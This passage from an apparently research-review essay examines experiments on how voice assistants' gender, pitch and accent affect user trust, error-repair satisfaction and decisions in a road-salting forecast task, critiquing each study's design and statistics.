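Every group in the thesis and the 2014 experiment saw a reliability figure. The two studies can therefore show whether stereotypes depend on how high the figure is, but not whether displaying one reduces them. A 45% figure might even strengthen stereotypes by prompting people to look for someone to blame. The experiment on faces by Rezlescu and colleagues compared results with and without a summary of the partner's past behaviour, and the summary removed most of the advantage of a trustworthy face.

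No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have varied both an assistant's voice and a displayed accuracy figure. The thesis therefore remains the closest test, despite its flaws and its reliance on ratings. The medical-guidance experiments by Goodman and Mayhorn compared voices but did not vary the assistants' reliability.

### When the assistant makes a mistake

Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, studied errors that users could see for themselves. In a laboratory, 40 people each completed six online shopping tasks with what they thought was a prototype smart speaker, but an experimenter behind a partition controlled its replies. In every task, the assistant misunderstood one of the five items on the list, for example by offering a flower to someone who wanted flour. It found the right item on the second attempt and then either apologised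 or offered a $10 credit.

Each participant heard a feminine, a masculine and a gender-ambiguous voice, once with each kind of repair. They rated the feminine voice as slightly more competent than the masculine one (4.00 against 3.83) and warmer than the ambiguous one (4.03 against 3.79). But the voice made no significant difference to their satisfaction with how the assistant handled its mistake. The kind of repair mattered more, with satisfaction averaging 4.47 for the credit and 4.22 for the apology. The researchers had expected apologies to suit feminine voices and compensation to suit masculine ones, but none of these ratings showed that pattern.

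All the assistants made and corrected the same kind of error, so participants had no good reason to think one more competent than another. The feminine voice still had a small advantage after this short experience of equal performance. However, participants also found that voice more human-like than the others, and the experiment used only one voice of each kind. As in other studies, they may have been responding to how natural it sounded.

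The experiment can't show whether errors make gender bias stronger or weaker, since no assistant completed a task without an error. The feminine voice might have had the same advantage if the assistants had made no mistakes. Mahmood and Huang also did not ask about trust or let participants choose which assistant to use again.

The paper reports more bias among men. When an assistant apologised, men averaged 1.47 non-verbal reactions to the feminine voice and 0.61 to the masculine one. The researchers interpret this as a preference for apologetic feminine assistants, but they counted frowns and head shakes as well as smiles and nods. Men also interrupted the assistant during its errors about twice as often as women did (19.8% of cases compared with 9.6%). This did not depend on the assistant's voice, so it is better evidence of how men treat assistants in general than of voice bias.

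Seeing an assistant make errors can change how people behave towards it. In *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2020) told people that earlier users had rated an assistant 4.9 or 1.4 out of 5. The highly rated assistant then answered every question correctly, while the other got some wrong. The researchers used laboratory recordings of 50 people to train a program to tell from a person's speech which assistant they were using. The program was right up to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

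Of the five people whose speech changed most, the majority spoke faster and at a higher pitch to the reliable assistant. This is useful evidence because people's speech may reveal distrust without anyone asking them for a rating. But the low rating and the wrong answers always came together, so the experiment can't show which mattered. It also did not vary the assistant's voice.

### Deciding when to salt the roads

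In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) used weather forecasts to study how assistants advise people when the answer is uncertain. Their 218 participants had an imaginary budget of $12,000 and decided on each of 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted cost $3,000 if the temperature fell below freezing. The sensible rule was therefore to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three.

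Each participant received all 12 forecasts in the same form, either as a graph, as a written description or in one of six synthetic American voices. There was a high, a medium and a low voice for each gender. The spoken and written forecasts gave the most likely temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, and the extremes. They came with a curve that showed the shape of the forecast but had no temperature scale.

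The voice's gender, pitch and speed did not significantly affect how good people's decisions were or how much they trusted the forecasts. But people who heard the forecasts made fewer sensible decisions than those who read the same words, and more often risked leaving the roads unsalted when they should have used salt. They were also more confident, averaging 85.5 on a scale from 50 to 100, compared with 82.4 for readers. Spoken numbers are harder to remember, and few listeners wrote them down.

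### Did behaviour outweigh the voice?

Stokes and colleagues suggest that information about how reliably a speaker behaves might outweigh voice biases. They cite Knight's investment game, but it offers limited support because it never established an initial voice bias that the returns could remove.

The road-salting experiment doesn't support it either, because participants never learned whether the temperature had fallen below freezing. The researchers withheld the outcomes to prevent people from learning as they went. Participants also saw no accuracy figure, so after 12 forecasts they knew no more about how often the voice was right than after the first.

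The researchers also suggest that the curve may have made every voice seem accurate. But the curve had no temperature scale, so listeners could not use it to check the numbers they heard. At most, they could see whether the forecast leaned towards warmer or colder temperatures. Some found the curve confusing.

A more likely explanation for the lack of a voice effect on decisions is that the forecasts contained enough information to decide, so people had less reason to be guided by the voice. For example, if a forecast gives a 50% chance of a temperature between 34 and 36°F, with an equal chance of warmer or colder weather, the chance of it falling below 32°F is under 25%. Salt is then a waste of money whichever voice reads the forecast.

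The experiment was also too small to rule out modest effects on trust. If the eight groups were equal in size, only about 27 people heard each voice, and about 82 heard a voice of each gender. The experiment could therefore reliably detect only a gender difference of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, nearly five times the smallest difference that Busby's political phone calls could reliably detect.

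The measure of trust may have hidden an effect too. It averaged ratings of how clear, accurate and useful the forecast was, so someone could dislike or distrust the speaker and still give the forecast high marks for clarity. The six voices were also fairly similar, as the researchers acknowledge, and each person heard only one, so there was no contrast to draw attention to the voice.

In a smaller follow-up with 90 people, forecasts in two Indian-accented voices and a Kenyan woman's voice received lower trust ratings than those in American and British voices, but forecasts in a Kenyan man's voice did not. More distinctive voices may therefore matter even in this task, but with about 13 people per voice and no significance tests, the differences could easily be chance. People may also have rated clarity lower because they found an unfamiliar accent hard to follow, which would not be a bias.

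A voice can fail to affect decisions even when listeners know nothing about the speaker's reliability. In the self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, no diagnosis counted as correct, so participants never found out whether the AI was right. Even so, the human-like and machine-like voices did not detectably differ in their influence. To test whether behaviour outweighs voice, researchers could repeat the road-salting task and tell only half of the participants what happened each night. If the voice affected trust only in the other half, Stokes and colleagues' explanation would be much better supported.

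### Sounding sure

Pitch was the only voice feature that made a significant difference, and it affected people's confidence in their own decisions. A voice one standard deviation higher than average for its gender raised that confidence by about 2 points on the 50-to-100 scale. Stokes and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because people often consider lower voices more authoritative.

The effect is less certain than the paper's range of 1.15 to 2.87 points suggests, because the reported p-value of .021 implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 3.7. With only six voices, something other than pitch could be responsible. The researchers point out that the voices that inspired the most confidence pronounced the "t" between vowels crisply, while those that inspired the least softened it. The lower voices may also have sounded creaky, which some listeners dislike.

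If the effect is real, it is small but unwelcome, because the higher voices made people more confident without improving their decisions. An overconfident user sees less reason to check a forecast or ask for a second opinion. Trust ratings did not change with pitch, so they would not reveal this problem.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research showing that hesitations, speed and pitch affect how confident a speaker sounds. These cues can be useful in human conversation, because people often hesitate when they are unsure. But a synthetic voice can sound equally confident whether its answer is correct or invented, unless its designers link its tone to the system's uncertainty. The 42 people in the Clemson thesis who judged the assistant by how confident it sounded were therefore relying on a cue that contained no information about its accuracy.

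Stokes's team tried to make the voices sound uncertain when the wording was uncertain, slowing phrases such as "could potentially" to 65% of normal speed and lowering their pitch slightly. They did this in every spoken forecast, so the experiment can't show whether stated uncertainty makes listeners pay more or less attention to the voice. Researchers could test this by having several voices give the same advice with and without the cautious wording.
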